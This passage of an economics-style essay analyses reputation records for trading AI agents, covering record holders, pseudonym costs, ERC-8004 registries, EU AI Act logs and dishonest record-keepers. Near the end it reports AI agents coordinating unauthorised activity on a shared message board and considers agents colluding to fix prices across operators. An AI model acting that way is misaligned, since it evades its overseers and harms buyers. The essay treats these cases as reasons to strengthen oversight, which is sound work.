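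An operator might do this on purpose, by building a good record with a careful model and then switching to a cheaper one. Human sellers face a similar temptation. Bhaskar and Thomas describe an economic model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which buyers have limited information about a seller's past, and the seller repeatedly builds a reputation and then exploits it.

Starting a new record whenever the model changes would let an operator who had cheated get a clean record by installing an update, much as Pei's players can erase their own entries.

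A bad entry helps predict what the seller will do and helps punish whoever profited from the offence. A new model makes the prediction less reliable, but the operator that kept the money can still be punished. Bad entries should therefore count against the operator for their full term, whatever model it now runs. Good entries should count for less after a change of model, until the new one has completed some sales. This is hard on an operator that replaced a faulty model in good faith, which is another reason to keep terms short.

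To apply such a rule, a reader must know which software made each sale. The OpenTelemetry conventions already have a field for the model. The log would also need to show when the instructions changed, but an operator may not want to publish the instructions themselves. It could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. A buyer could then see that a seller's instructions had changed that morning but couldn't read them, so it couldn't tell whether the change corrected a spelling mistake or told the software to start cheating.

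## Whose record is it when an AI instance lasts for one task?

Recording bad entries against the operator, whatever model it runs, assumes that the operator is the right party to hold responsible. In the dataset sale, the operator wrote the instructions, but a record-keeper could also file the entry under the instance that wrote the invented prices, the version of the model it was running, or the developer that trained the model.

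An entry deters cheating only if its holder can influence how the agent behaves, will still have something to lose when later partners read the entry, and cannot easily take a new name. The table compares five possible holders. A deployment here means a model together with its instructions and tools.

| Record holder | Who loses by a bad entry | Who controls the conduct | How easily the name changes |
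|---|---|---|---|
| **Instance** | Nobody, if it ends with the sale | The instance, within limits that others set | Every task starts a new one |
| **Model version** | The developer and every operator that uses the version | The developer, through training | With each release |
| **Deployment** | The operator, until it replaces the deployment | The operator | With any edit to the instructions |
| **Operator** | The operator, which keeps the money | The operator, which picks the model and writes the instructions | By opening a new account or, at more cost, founding a new company |
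| **Developer** | The developer, if customers leave | The developer in general, but it takes no part in the sale | Rarely, because a well-known name is valuable |

The operator comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It is weakest in the last column, since a new account may cost almost nothing. A developer can't disappear so easily, but it gains little from any one sale and may never hear of it.

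### Firms whose owners come and go

Economists have studied the same problem in people. A trader about to retire has no later dealings to lose by cheating. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps asked how a firm can keep a reputation when the people in it are temporary. He imagined a series of owners who each run the business for one period, having bought its name from the previous owner. Customers trust the name until an owner abuses that trust, and then the name is worthless. A departing owner therefore stays honest to protect the price the next owner will pay for the name.

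Suppose each owner of a data-selling firm makes one sale and sells the firm's name one period later. Let the extra gain from cheating, g, be 2 and the discount factor, delta, be 0.8. A name that stays good forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. An honest owner earns 1 from the sale and later gets 5 for the name, which is worth 4 today, for a total of 5. A cheat earns 3 and has nothing to sell. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating whenever g is at most delta/(1 − delta), the same condition that applies to a trader who stays in business forever and loses all future trade by cheating.

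The next owner must be able to read the firm's record and afford its name. There must also be no known last owner. If everyone knew that the name would expire with its hundredth owner, that owner could not resell it and would cheat. Customers would expect this and stay away, so nobody would buy the name from the ninety-ninth owner, who would then cheat too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner.

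Like the firm's staff, an AI instance doesn't own the name or receive the price when the name is sold. Kreps's argument therefore applies to the operator, which has a reason to choose a model and instructions that keep the name valuable.

Steven Tadelis studied markets in which a business's name can be sold without customers knowing. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), he found that being able to sell a name gives owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as young owners have. But good names do not go only to good owners. If they did, customers would trust a good name completely, and less able owners would be willing to pay for that trust. A good record therefore works better as an incentive for the owner who built it than as a predictor of the next owner's behavior.

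Tadelis found that making every sale of a name public, which would seem to solve this, can leave people worse off overall. In the example, a departing owner stays honest only if the name sells for at least 2.5, half its full value. If customers ignored the record after every sale, no one would pay for the name and the owner would cheat.

### Organisations whose members overlap

A group can also keep its members honest without selling its name if their terms overlap, as Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 for organisations that outlast their members. Suppose each member serves one period as a junior and then one as a senior. A junior can give up 1 unit of benefit to give the senior 3, and members value a benefit next period at 0.8 times the same benefit now (a delta of 0.8). If each junior helps only seniors who followed this same rule as juniors, a junior who helps gives up 1 now for a later favour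 worth 2.4 today. Seniors help nobody, because they leave before anyone can withhold a favour in response.

In 1992 Michihiro Kandori and Lones Smith extended this reasoning to many other games, provided that members live long enough and overlap for long enough. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) notes that the players in this literature are not anonymous. Each junior has to know what this particular senior did.

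An instance that ends with its first task never becomes a senior. One that keeps its memory through 100 tasks could have reasons to behave well in most of them, but in its last task it has the same problem as an instance that lasts for only one.

### Towns that answered for their merchants

Medieval trade offers a possible precedent for holding a group responsible for one member's conduct. Greif described a "community responsibility system", which Edwards and Ogilvie summarise. If a merchant defaulted on a merchant from another town and the defaulter's home court did not compensate the victim, the victim's court imprisoned other merchants from the defaulter's town and seized their goods. The defaulter's town then had to either provide justice or stop trading with the victim's town.

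Under this system, a lender who knew where a merchant came from didn't need to know much else about him. The town would still be there after the merchant had left the fair, and it could punish him when he came home. It took responsibility for its merchants much as an operator takes responsibility for its instances.

Greif gave the Champagne fairs as a prime example, but Edwards and Ogilvie dispute it. He wrote that the fair authorities gave up legal rights over visiting merchants, who answered only to the consuls of their own communities. Edwards and Ogilvie find no consul at the fairs before 1245, some sixty years after foreign merchants began to come in large numbers. Only the Italians and Provençals ever had consuls who could judge disputes, and only those within their own group. The Flemish, who were among the most important traders, never had any consuls.

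The fair-ban was a collective punishment, but public officials imposed it, and the counts of Champagne protected visitors from all other reprisals. Merchant communities also seem to have had little power to make a debtor pay. In 1294 an officer of the fairs brought the consuls of Siena's merchant guild a request to prosecute a Sienese debtor. They returned it immediately and told him to take it to the town's chief magistrate, who had more power.

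In the dispute over the Florentine in London, the officials threatened to ban London's merchants rather than Florence's. They held London responsible because its court had the debtor within reach and had refused to make him pay.

Edwards and Ogilvie's evidence counts against Greif's account of who ran the system, but not against the logic of group liability. It also suggests which group to hold liable. Agents that run on the same model under different operators are like other Florentines, because they share an origin with the offender but have no power over it. The operator has that power, and a marketplace that can freeze the offender's account may have it too.

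### A thousand copies under one name

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of a data seller, each copy makes one sale per round, and 1% of honest sales produce a bad entry by mistake. About ten bad entries per round are then normal, so buyers cannot abandon the operator over a single one. If they instead abandon it for good after any round with more than 20, an honest operator would exceed that limit in fewer than one round in 500.

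With g = 2 and a delta of 0.8, the operator should expect to lose by cheating even one buyer, although the line seems to leave room to cheat a few in every round. Cheating one buyer brings in 2 but raises the chance of crossing the line by about 0.18 percentage points. Crossing it would lose the operator future trade worth about 4,000, so the expected loss is about 7.

Now suppose that 1,000 different operators each run one of these copies, and buyers keep a single record for the model they share. One act of cheating raises the chance of a boycott by the same 0.18 percentage points. But in a boycott the cheating operator loses only its own future trade, which is worth 4, so its expected loss from cheating is 0.007, while its gain is still 2. Every operator would cheat, and the model would lose its good reputation after the first round.

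Group liability therefore works for copies under one operator, because the party that keeps the gain also bears the whole loss. A model version's failure rate can help buyers predict what an unfamiliar seller will do, but it gives the seller almost no reason to behave well.

The calculation assumes that mistakes happen independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same software. One corrupted price feed could produce 1,000 bad entries in a single round and ruin an honest operator. The record-keeper could count failures with a common cause as one, but an operator that had cheated everyone would claim a common cause too. The law merchant's rule works better here, because an operator that pays the damages keeps a clean record whatever the cause.

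### What a new name has to cost

Holding the operator responsible achieves nothing if it can cheat and then return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can freely change their names. Much cooperation is still possible, but newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, because otherwise cheats could escape punishment by returning as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better.

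The size of the dues follows from the temptation to cheat. A seller that cheats and changes its name gains g now and pays the dues at its next dealing, so the dues must be at least g/delta. With g = 2 and a delta of 0.8, that is 2.5 times the profit on an honest sale. Newcomers could pay in several ways:

- **A fee.** The newcomer pays 2.5 to register.
- **A waiting period.** Buyers refuse its first four deals, which costs it 2.95. Refusing three would cost it 2.44, which is slightly too little.
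- **One bad deal.** It lets its first partner cheat it, and gets −1.5 where it would have had 1.

Honest newcomers also face the four-deal wait, which takes away 59% of what a new seller could expect to earn over its life. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee lets buyers trust newcomers at once but keeps out those who expect to earn little. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest sellers, who would lose only the use of the money.

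The dues also have to grow with the number of buyers a newcomer can cheat before anyone complains. A seller that can make 1,000 sales in its first minute would have to put down 2,500 times what it earns on an honest sale, or $25 if it earns one cent. A marketplace could instead limit new sellers to a few sales at a time.

Clark and colleagues (2019) reached a more pessimistic result for records that show only the holder's own actions. If players can erase such records, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to cheat. Letting established players take advantage of newcomers doesn't sustain honesty here as it does in Friedman and Resnick's model. The difference is probably that players in that model can tell whether someone cheated a newcomer, as the convention allows, or an equal.

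One party can also operate under many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. An operator who controls both a seller and a buyer can have them trade with each other until the seller looks established. If buyers accepted four completed sales as proof of good conduct, the operator could fake them under x402 for less than a twentieth of a cent in network charges, whereas the dues in the example need to be 2.5 cents.

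Clark and colleagues guard against invented transactions by recording only cheating, since players have no reason to forge entries against themselves. But a new name has no bad entries either, so this works only if players can't escape their records by changing names. Where new names are easy to get, buyers want a record of good conduct, which a party with several names can fake. A fee or deposit avoids this problem because the newcomer has to pay someone else.

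Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is to give each person one free name that they can never replace. An intermediary checks who is applying, and cryptography prevents it from learning which name went to whom. People could then trade without revealing their identity but could not start again under a new name. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to operators, because an operator can create instances without limit.

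### Which identity current proposals record

Proposals for identifying AI agents differ in what they identify. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes identifiers for individual instances, which could come with information such as past incidents involving the system. An instance's identifier helps an investigator find the right log, but it deters misconduct only if it also leads to a party with something to lose.

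In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and co-authors propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law already recognises. A bad entry could then follow the company from one agent to the next, and escaping it would cost at least as much as founding a new company.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to link an agent to the user who sent it. It builds on the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third states what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. A seller cheated by a buying agent could record the complaint against the user, and the third credential would help show whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. How easily that user could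 return under another name would depend on who issues the user's credential.

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its first draft, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025), tied each agent to a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable ownership only as a possible future direction. In the later version on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page, every registered agent is a token, a unique digital item that a blockchain account can own. The token's owner owns the agent and can transfer it to someone else.

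*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how the standard works in practice. The registry files ratings under the agent's number, so they stay with the token when it changes owners. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to set another.

ERC-8004 has created something close to the market for names that Kreps and Tadelis described. A departing owner has a reason to protect a rating it can sell, and a buyer of data can't assume the current owner earned that rating. The blockchain shows every transfer of the token, so customers can give less weight to earlier ratings. But an owner can also sell the secret key to the account that holds the token, which leaves no record of a transfer. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* would let an agent's registration belong to another token, so whoever buys that token also gets the identity.

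The token does not identify the software. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called this a big gap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, its service address, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. With this information, a reader would know whom to punish and have a basis for predicting what the agent will do. Somebody would also have to check that the operator had named the right model.

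Even a firm that wants a lasting record can find its history recorded under someone else's name. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion described a company whose payments go through a regulated custodian. The custodian signs each payment and the accompanying feedback, so the history builds up under the custodian's key. If the company changes custodians, it leaves that history behind. The contributor suggested a certificate in which the agent's identity authorises the custodian's key, so that the registry could credit the history to the agent.

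### How people have used ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives an updated count of 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September. It notes that a registry entry means only as much as it cost to create, and anyone can register.

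Knowing who owns a token often doesn't tell you who runs the agent. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the registered agents, and one transaction created 182 of them. Some large owners are platforms that register agents for other people. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 in a shared contract, each linked to a different service. If a record-keeper attributed every entry to the account that held the token, all the services in that contract would be held responsible for one another's actions, like the 1,000 operators who shared a model.

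*Web3 x AI Agents* also finds the opposite pattern, in which many accounts appear to belong to one party. It notes that the two patterns get around different countermeasures. A limit on registrations per account would stop someone from registering thousands of agents from one account, but not from opening thousands of accounts.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each "principal", the party behind a set of accounts. They suggest identifying principals either by requiring proof of identity or by tracing which account first sent money to each of the others and grouping those with a common source. They used the tracing method to look for false reviewers, and a record-keeper could use it to connect a new seller with an old offender. Shared funding is imperfect evidence, because unrelated people may have received their first money from the same exchange, and a careful cheat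 can use several sources.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that most feedback in the registry came from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely rated other agents. The ratings therefore offer little evidence so far of whether a tradeable token would keep an agent's owner honest towards another agent.

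## Who must be able to read the record?

Anyone can look up an agent's ratings on a public blockchain, but keeping agents honest requires far fewer readers. In the model of Clark and colleagues, two players who meet see only each other's records. The essential reader is the next partner, who must see the record before committing to the deal. In a sale under x402, the buyer must read the seller's record before signing the payment, since nobody can reverse it.

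Each party also needs to read its own record. In Clark and colleagues' strategies, a player's action depends on both players' records, because a player in bad standing should expect its partner to cheat or refuse. A merchant would remember leaving a judgment unpaid, but an AI instance that starts with the sale has no memory of earlier dealings, so it has to look up its own operator's standing as well as its partner's.

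### Knowing what the other side has read

Clark and colleagues call these strategies "pairwise-public", meaning that each player acts only on facts that both partners know. Suppose instead that a buyer has read a bad entry about a seller who doesn't know the entry exists. The buyer follows the rule and cheats. The seller still believes it is in good standing, so it delivers the file and loses l.

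Even the suspicion of a hidden entry makes honesty harder. Take g = 2, l = 1.5 and a delta of 0.8, and suppose a seller that cheats an honest buyer loses all its future trade, which is worth 4. A seller whose buyer cheats keeps its good standing whatever it did itself. Let p be the chance, as the seller sees it, that the buyer is about to cheat:

- If the seller is honest, it gets 1 from an honest buyer and −1.5 from a cheat, or 1 − 2.5p on average.
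- If the seller cheats, it gains 3 from an honest buyer but loses future trade worth 4. It gets 0 from a cheat, so its average is −(1 − p).

Honesty is better only if p is below about 57%. If the penalty is 2.5 instead of 4, the limit falls to 25%. The buyer may have similar doubts about the seller, and each side's doubts give the other more reason to worry.

The law merchant avoids this problem because both partners learn the result of every query. A record-keeper for AI agents could do the same by sending both sides the same dated answer. Hidden entries also do less harm if agents can decline a deal, because the buyer then refuses and the seller loses only the effort of making an offer.

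### Why buyers stop checking

In Milgrom and colleagues' account, a trader who keeps informed about cheats supplies a public good. Their law merchant rewards this by hearing appeals only from traders who checked the other party's record before dealing. Without some such reward, traders have little reason to read the record.

Suppose a query costs 0.01 and only the seller can cheat. A buyer who finds a bad entry and refuses to trade avoids a loss of 1.5, so the query is worth its cost only if more than one seller in 150 is in bad standing. A record that deters cheating well can bring the share below that, and buyers who consider only their own purchase will then stop checking.

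If too many buyers stop reading the record, it no longer deters anyone from cheating. A seller in bad standing loses the business of buyers who read the record but can still cheat the rest, earning 3 each time if g = 2. If a third of buyers don't read it, the seller averages 1 per dealing, as much as an honest seller. At a delta of 0.8, at least five buyers in six must read the record. With exactly five in six reading, a seller who cheats loses half a unit in each later dealing, which is worth 2 today and just cancels the gain from cheating.

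People may need less supervision than this. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, behaviour improved even though most investors never looked at the record. But a marketplace for AI agents can easily make them check the record more often, by refusing to pass on any payment that comes without a recent answer from the record-keeper.

Earlier institutions found other ways to get the record read:

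| Arrangement | Who reads | Who pays | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query to a record-keeper** | The two partners, before a deal | The trader who asks | Judgments that the loser has paid |
| **Gate** | The gatekeeper, when somebody applies to enter | Applicants and members, through fees | The applicant's history, apart from the decision |
| **Trade association** | All members, once somebody fails to pay | Members, through dues, and the parties to a dispute | Disputes whose losers pay promptly |
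| **Credit bureau** | Lenders that supply data of their own | Lenders, in fees and in data | Sometimes which lender made each loan |

### Diamond and cotton traders

The Diamond Dealers Club in New York controlled who could enter its trading hall, whereas historians have found little evidence that the Champagne fairs turned away merchants with unpaid judgments. The club had 2,000 members when Bernstein (1992) studied it in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. An applicant needed at least two years in the trade, and the club displayed his picture for ten days so that members could object. New members paid $5,000 and spent two years on probation. A dealer from out of town could enter the hall only if a member introduced him and guaranteed his debts there.

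Screening applicants requires a committee to read the record, so individual dealers cannot leave the reading to one another. But a member may start cheating after he is admitted, so the club also needed a way to spread news about existing members.

The diamond club required members to bring their disputes to its arbitrators instead of to court. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment. The arbitrators gave no reasons for their decisions, and the club kept the case and its outcome secret if the loser paid. If he had not complied within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his picture on its premises. It also informed the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of 20 diamond exchanges, which had agreed to enforce one another's judgments.

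Like the law merchant, the club published only unpaid judgments, but its members learned of them without having to ask. Keeping paid judgments secret gave a losing dealer a reason to pay quickly, since prompt payment limited the damage to his reputation. Bernstein suggests that this is why outsiders who knew they were in the wrong sometimes asked the club to hear a case. Members could not tell from the official record whether a dealer had never cheated or had often cheated and always paid. Some results leaked out through gossip, though, so members might notice if the same name kept coming up.

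*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) reports that the main tribunal for disputes between cotton merchants and textile mills removes the parties' names from its written opinions and sends them to every member of both sides' associations, so members can learn how the arbitrators read the rules. In earlier years the associations also sent out the parties' arguments and evidence, which made it easier for members to judge whether the tribunal was impartial.

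In important cases, members soon learn the names through gossip. Bernstein suggests that they benefit from keeping those names out of print. An opinion may show that a firm is close to failing, and members can protect themselves before railways, truckers and insurers find out. Those outsiders may be owed money too, so a record that only members can read may protect the members at the outsiders' expense.

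Cotton traders also limited what the victim of a broken contract had to reveal. A buyer whose cotton never arrived could claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus a small penalty, without disclosing its profit margins, stocks or customers. At the Memphis Cotton Exchange, a buyer could claim ten cents a bale for each day of delay, or up to 25 cents if it proved that it had lost that much.

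Fixed damages would have the same advantage in the dataset sale. The buyer could show that the prices in the file were wrong without explaining what it had planned to do with them. The damages might not cover its loss, but the law merchant's system doesn't require them to.

Neither industry relied on reputation alone, because courts would enforce both industries' arbitration awards. Membership was also valuable. Club members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and a cotton merchant's profits depended heavily on belonging to a shippers' association. An AI agent that can sell the same data on ten other marketplaces would lose much less by being expelled from one.

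### Lenders who must contribute before they can read

Lenders compete, so each would like to read its rivals' records while keeping its own private. Jappelli and Pagano (2005), in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*, explain that credit bureaus solve this problem through reciprocity. A lender gets access only if it supplies accurate data on time, and bureaus fine or expel lenders that don't. Daniel Klein had already modelled this kind of sharing in *Promise Keeping in the Great Society* (1992).

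In many countries the central bank runs a public credit register, and lenders have to report to it. A lender that consults the register typically sees how much an applicant owes in total, but not the individual loans. It learns whether the applicant is taking on too much debt without learning much about its rivals' business.

Pagano and Jappelli's *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* finds that lenders have more reason to share information through a voluntary bureau when borrowers move around a lot and the market is large, and less when lenders fear new competitors. AI agents constantly meet strangers, so shared records would be useful to them. But a marketplace with years of records has an advantage over newcomers that it would lose by sharing.

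*The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2009) measured what happened when lenders in Guatemala gained access to one another's records. In 2001 the country's three main providers of microfinance, small loans to people who often have no collateral, agreed to form a bureau called Crediref. Only lenders that contributed data could consult it, and its reports hid the name of the lender behind each loan, which made it harder to poach a rival's best customers. A check cost between $0.67 and $1.60, depending on how many a lender made.

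One lender, Genesis, connected its 39 branches to the bureau in stages between August 2001 and January 2003, so de Janvry and colleagues could compare branches that had access with branches that did not yet have it. Among individual borrowers, the share who left after a loan rose by about 14 percentage points, and so did the share of loans going to new clients. The new clients were better risks. The share of their first loans with substantial late fees fell by 24%, and they were 53% more likely to borrow again. Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick (2005) found that arrears were 2 to 3.5 percentage points lower six months after a branch started using the bureau.

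Existing individual clients received larger loans and then repaid less reliably. De Janvry and colleagues can't tell how much of this the bureau caused. Genesis may have kept some clients because they had just had an unusually good period, in which case their repayment would have worsened anyway.

Genesis did not tell its borrowers about the bureau, and in a 2003 survey none of 184 clients knew that lenders were sharing information. The early gains therefore came almost entirely from choosing better borrowers, not from borrowers taking more care. In 2004 the researchers explained the bureau to a random selection of borrowing groups. Repayment improved only modestly and briefly. By then Genesis had dropped many of its worst borrowers, so the effect might have been larger if borrowers had known about the bureau from the start.

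These results suggest that a record known only to its readers can help them choose partners but can hardly deter anyone. To be deterred, an operator needs to know that future partners will see its bad entries. A record-keeper should therefore publish its access rules, even if it keeps the entries confidential.

Access to the record also hurt some borrowers. J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala* reports that the bureau shut out weaker borrowers, particularly women. But in the 2009 version of the study, the lender's own selection favoured women, and women lost more access to credit than men only after borrowing groups learned about the bureau and began to drop members.

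Giving readers more information can make a record less effective as a deterrent. Jappelli and Pagano describe a model in which lenders share only defaults. A borrower works hard to avoid defaulting because other lenders would take it as a sign that she is a bad risk. If the lenders also share evidence that she is a good risk, a single default harms her less, so she has less reason to avoid it. Similarly, a data seller with many satisfied customers on record might decide that cheating one buyer would do little harm to its reputation.

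### Logs kept under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, mainly for regulators and the companies themselves. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and let companies monitor the system. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

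These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. The date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover is 2 August 2028.

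An agent that sells stock-market data would not normally be high-risk. An agent that decides whether people can have a loan would be, and it might buy data from other agents to do so. But the Act gives those sellers no right to read its logs:

- **Regulators** can obtain them. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 78 then requires the authority to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.
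- **People affected by a decision** can, in certain cases, ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it under Article 86. This is a right to an explanation, and does not include the log.
- **Trading partners** have to negotiate access in a contract or ask a court for it during a dispute. The court will usually be too late, because a partner needs the record before it commits.

The logs might not help a trading partner much anyway. The Act sets out minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require a log to show whether an agent kept a promise to a supplier, though an operator could use the same software to record that.

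### A signed summary in place of the log

Operators have good reasons not to show partners a full log. A seller's log contains its customers' names, the prices they paid and perhaps the files themselves, and a rival could pose as a buyer to read them. A buyer's log reveals what data its trading program relies on. Many diamond dealers similarly did not want anyone to know which valuable stones they held.

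The next partner needs only the seller's standing. The record-keeper could work this out from the log and send both sides a short statement with a digital signature, a code that lets anyone check who issued the statement and that nobody has changed it. For the dataset sale, the statement could contain five items:

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| **The operator's registered identity** | Shows whose standing it is |
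| **The standing, good or bad, and the rule behind it** | Tells the partner how to act |
| **The time of the answer and when it expires** | Stops the seller from using an old answer after it has cheated |
| **A number for the proposed deal** | Links the answer to one sale, so that a buyer who refuses can later justify it |
| **A hash of the log** | Allows a judge to check later that nobody has altered the log |

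The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but somebody could guess a short entry, such as a price, and check the guess by computing its hash. The record-keeper can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

The record-keeper could stop rivals from checking a seller every day by answering only requests that the seller has signed. It would still learn who was about to trade with whom, which might be valuable. The seller could avoid this by carrying a statement signed by the record-keeper and showing it to each buyer. But a statement issued in the morning would still look good at noon, even if the seller had cheated 1,000 buyers since then. For agents that trade quickly, a fresh answer is probably worth the loss of privacy.

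### How shared records support collusion

The same mathematics applies to cooperation that harms everyone else. Suppose two sellers of market data each earn 1 per period if both keep to an agreed high price. If one secretly undercuts the other, it takes all the customers and earns nearly 2 per period until its rival finds out. Competition then drives both sellers' profits down to 0.

If the rival finds out after one period, the agreement holds at any delta of 0.5 or more. If it takes 12 periods, delta must be at least 0.94, because the seller that breaks the agreement keeps its extra profit for much longer. A log that showed every sale to both sellers would therefore help keep them honest with each other, which would make it far easier for them to run a cartel and keep prices high for their customers.

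American sugar refiners used shared information in this way. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied notes from the meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association formed in 1927 whose members refined nearly all the country's cane sugar. The Institute made the refiners' business practices uniform so that they could more easily detect secret price cuts, but it did not set prices or output directly. Members also used the meetings to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating. The second-order record serves the same purpose in Clark and colleagues' model.

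Refiners still cheated sometimes, and the others retaliated only in limited ways. Even so, Genesove and Mullin conclude that the system raised prices. In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute, objecting less to the open announcement of prices than to the steps refiners had taken to make one another stick to them.

Public records can have the same effect without any agreement to share them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They thought neither rising demand nor limited capacity could explain much of the increase.

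Sharing credit records can also weaken competition between banks. In a model by Gehrig and Stenbacka that Jappelli and Pagano cite, banks compete hard for new customers because they expect to profit later from what they learn about them. Sharing that information reduces the later profits, so banks compete less for new customers.

A group that jointly refuses to deal with an offender may also violate competition law, which prohibits some boycotts. In 1951 the Diamond Dealers Club faced an antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and it later warned members in its bylaws not to restrain trade. *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust* discusses the legal scholar Barak Richman's view that when a boycott supports trade where the courts cannot, courts should weigh its benefits against its harms.

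A record-keeper can make collusion harder by controlling what rivals see. A buyer needs to know whether a seller delivered what it promised, but not what other customers paid. The record-keeper could leave prices and customers' names out of its answers, and accept complaints only from the two parties to a deal. A seller could then get a bad entry for delivering a false file, but not for offering a discount.

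### What overseers need to see

These limits do not stop agents from exchanging information in other ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated unauthorised activity through a shared message board. Such activity might never appear in a record of completed sales. The people who oversee agents therefore need to read the messages as well as the standings, and need much wider access than the agents do.

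An operator usually sees only its own agents' side of a conversation. If agents from five operators agree to keep prices high, each of the five logs may look harmless. Someone, such as a marketplace or a regulator, must be able to combine the logs. This requires every operator to use the same number for the same deal and to keep accurate time. Operators must also store the messages in readable form, because a hash can be used to check that a message hasn't changed but not to recover its text.

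Overseers, like buyers, can neglect to read the record. Nobody can follow thousands of sales a minute, so overseers would have to rely on automatic alerts and read a sample of full conversations. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator could meet that duty for its own agents and still miss an agreement between its agents and somebody else's.

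Access this wide could be abused, since a person who could read every operator's messages would know the prices and plans of the whole market. The AI Act requires regulators to give reasons for a request and keep what they learn confidential, which is a sensible model. The system should also record who has read which logs, so that operators can find out if an overseer has misused them.

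## What keeps false entries and dishonest record-keepers in check?

An overseer with too much access can leak a market's secrets, but a record-keeper can do more damage because it decides what trading partners learn about each other. It could ruin an honest seller with a false answer, or sell a clean record to a cheat.

### A judge who demands bribes

Theorem 3 assumes an honest law merchant. In Theorem 4, Milgrom and colleagues let him extort money. Before two traders query him, he may demand a bribe from one who has a clean record. If the trader refuses and queries anyway, he will report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. The model commits him to carrying out this threat. (If he could back down, there would be an equilibrium in which traders ignored him and he did nothing.)

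A trader from whom the law merchant demands a bribe can't warn other traders, but it can hurt him by staying away, because he earns his income from query fees. If the trader has never paid a bribe, it refuses, skips the query and misses one deal, and the law merchant loses his fee. Once it has paid, it can expect a demand before every later deal, large enough to take everything it could gain by cheating. Its future trade is then worth nothing, so a trader who pays a bribe does best to cheat its current partner and ignore the judgment.

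Refusing therefore brings 0 now and 1 − Q in each later dealing. Paying a bribe of B brings 1 + g − Q − B now and nothing afterwards. For refusal to be the better choice however small the bribe, future trade must be worth at least 1 + g − Q, which rearranges to

g ≤ (1 − Q)(2 × delta − 1)/(1 − delta)

Theorem 3 required future trade to be worth only g. The extra 1 − Q is the profit on the honest deal that the trader gives up by refusing.

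All three of the 1990 paper's illustrative cases fail this stricter test. Future trade in them was worth exactly g, so each falls short by 1 − Q:

| Q | Delta | Actual g | Largest g that Theorem 4 allows | Delta that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.33/0.33 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.67 × 0.8/0.1 = 5.33 | 0.91 |

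The dataset sale meets the condition because its g of 2 is below 2.97, the largest value permitted when Q = 0.01 and delta is 0.8. Protection against this kind of extortion raises the minimum delta only modestly, from about 0.67 to 0.75. It also requires a trader to know whether it has ever paid a bribe, which an AI instance would have to find out from its operator.

### A cheat who pays to hide a judgment

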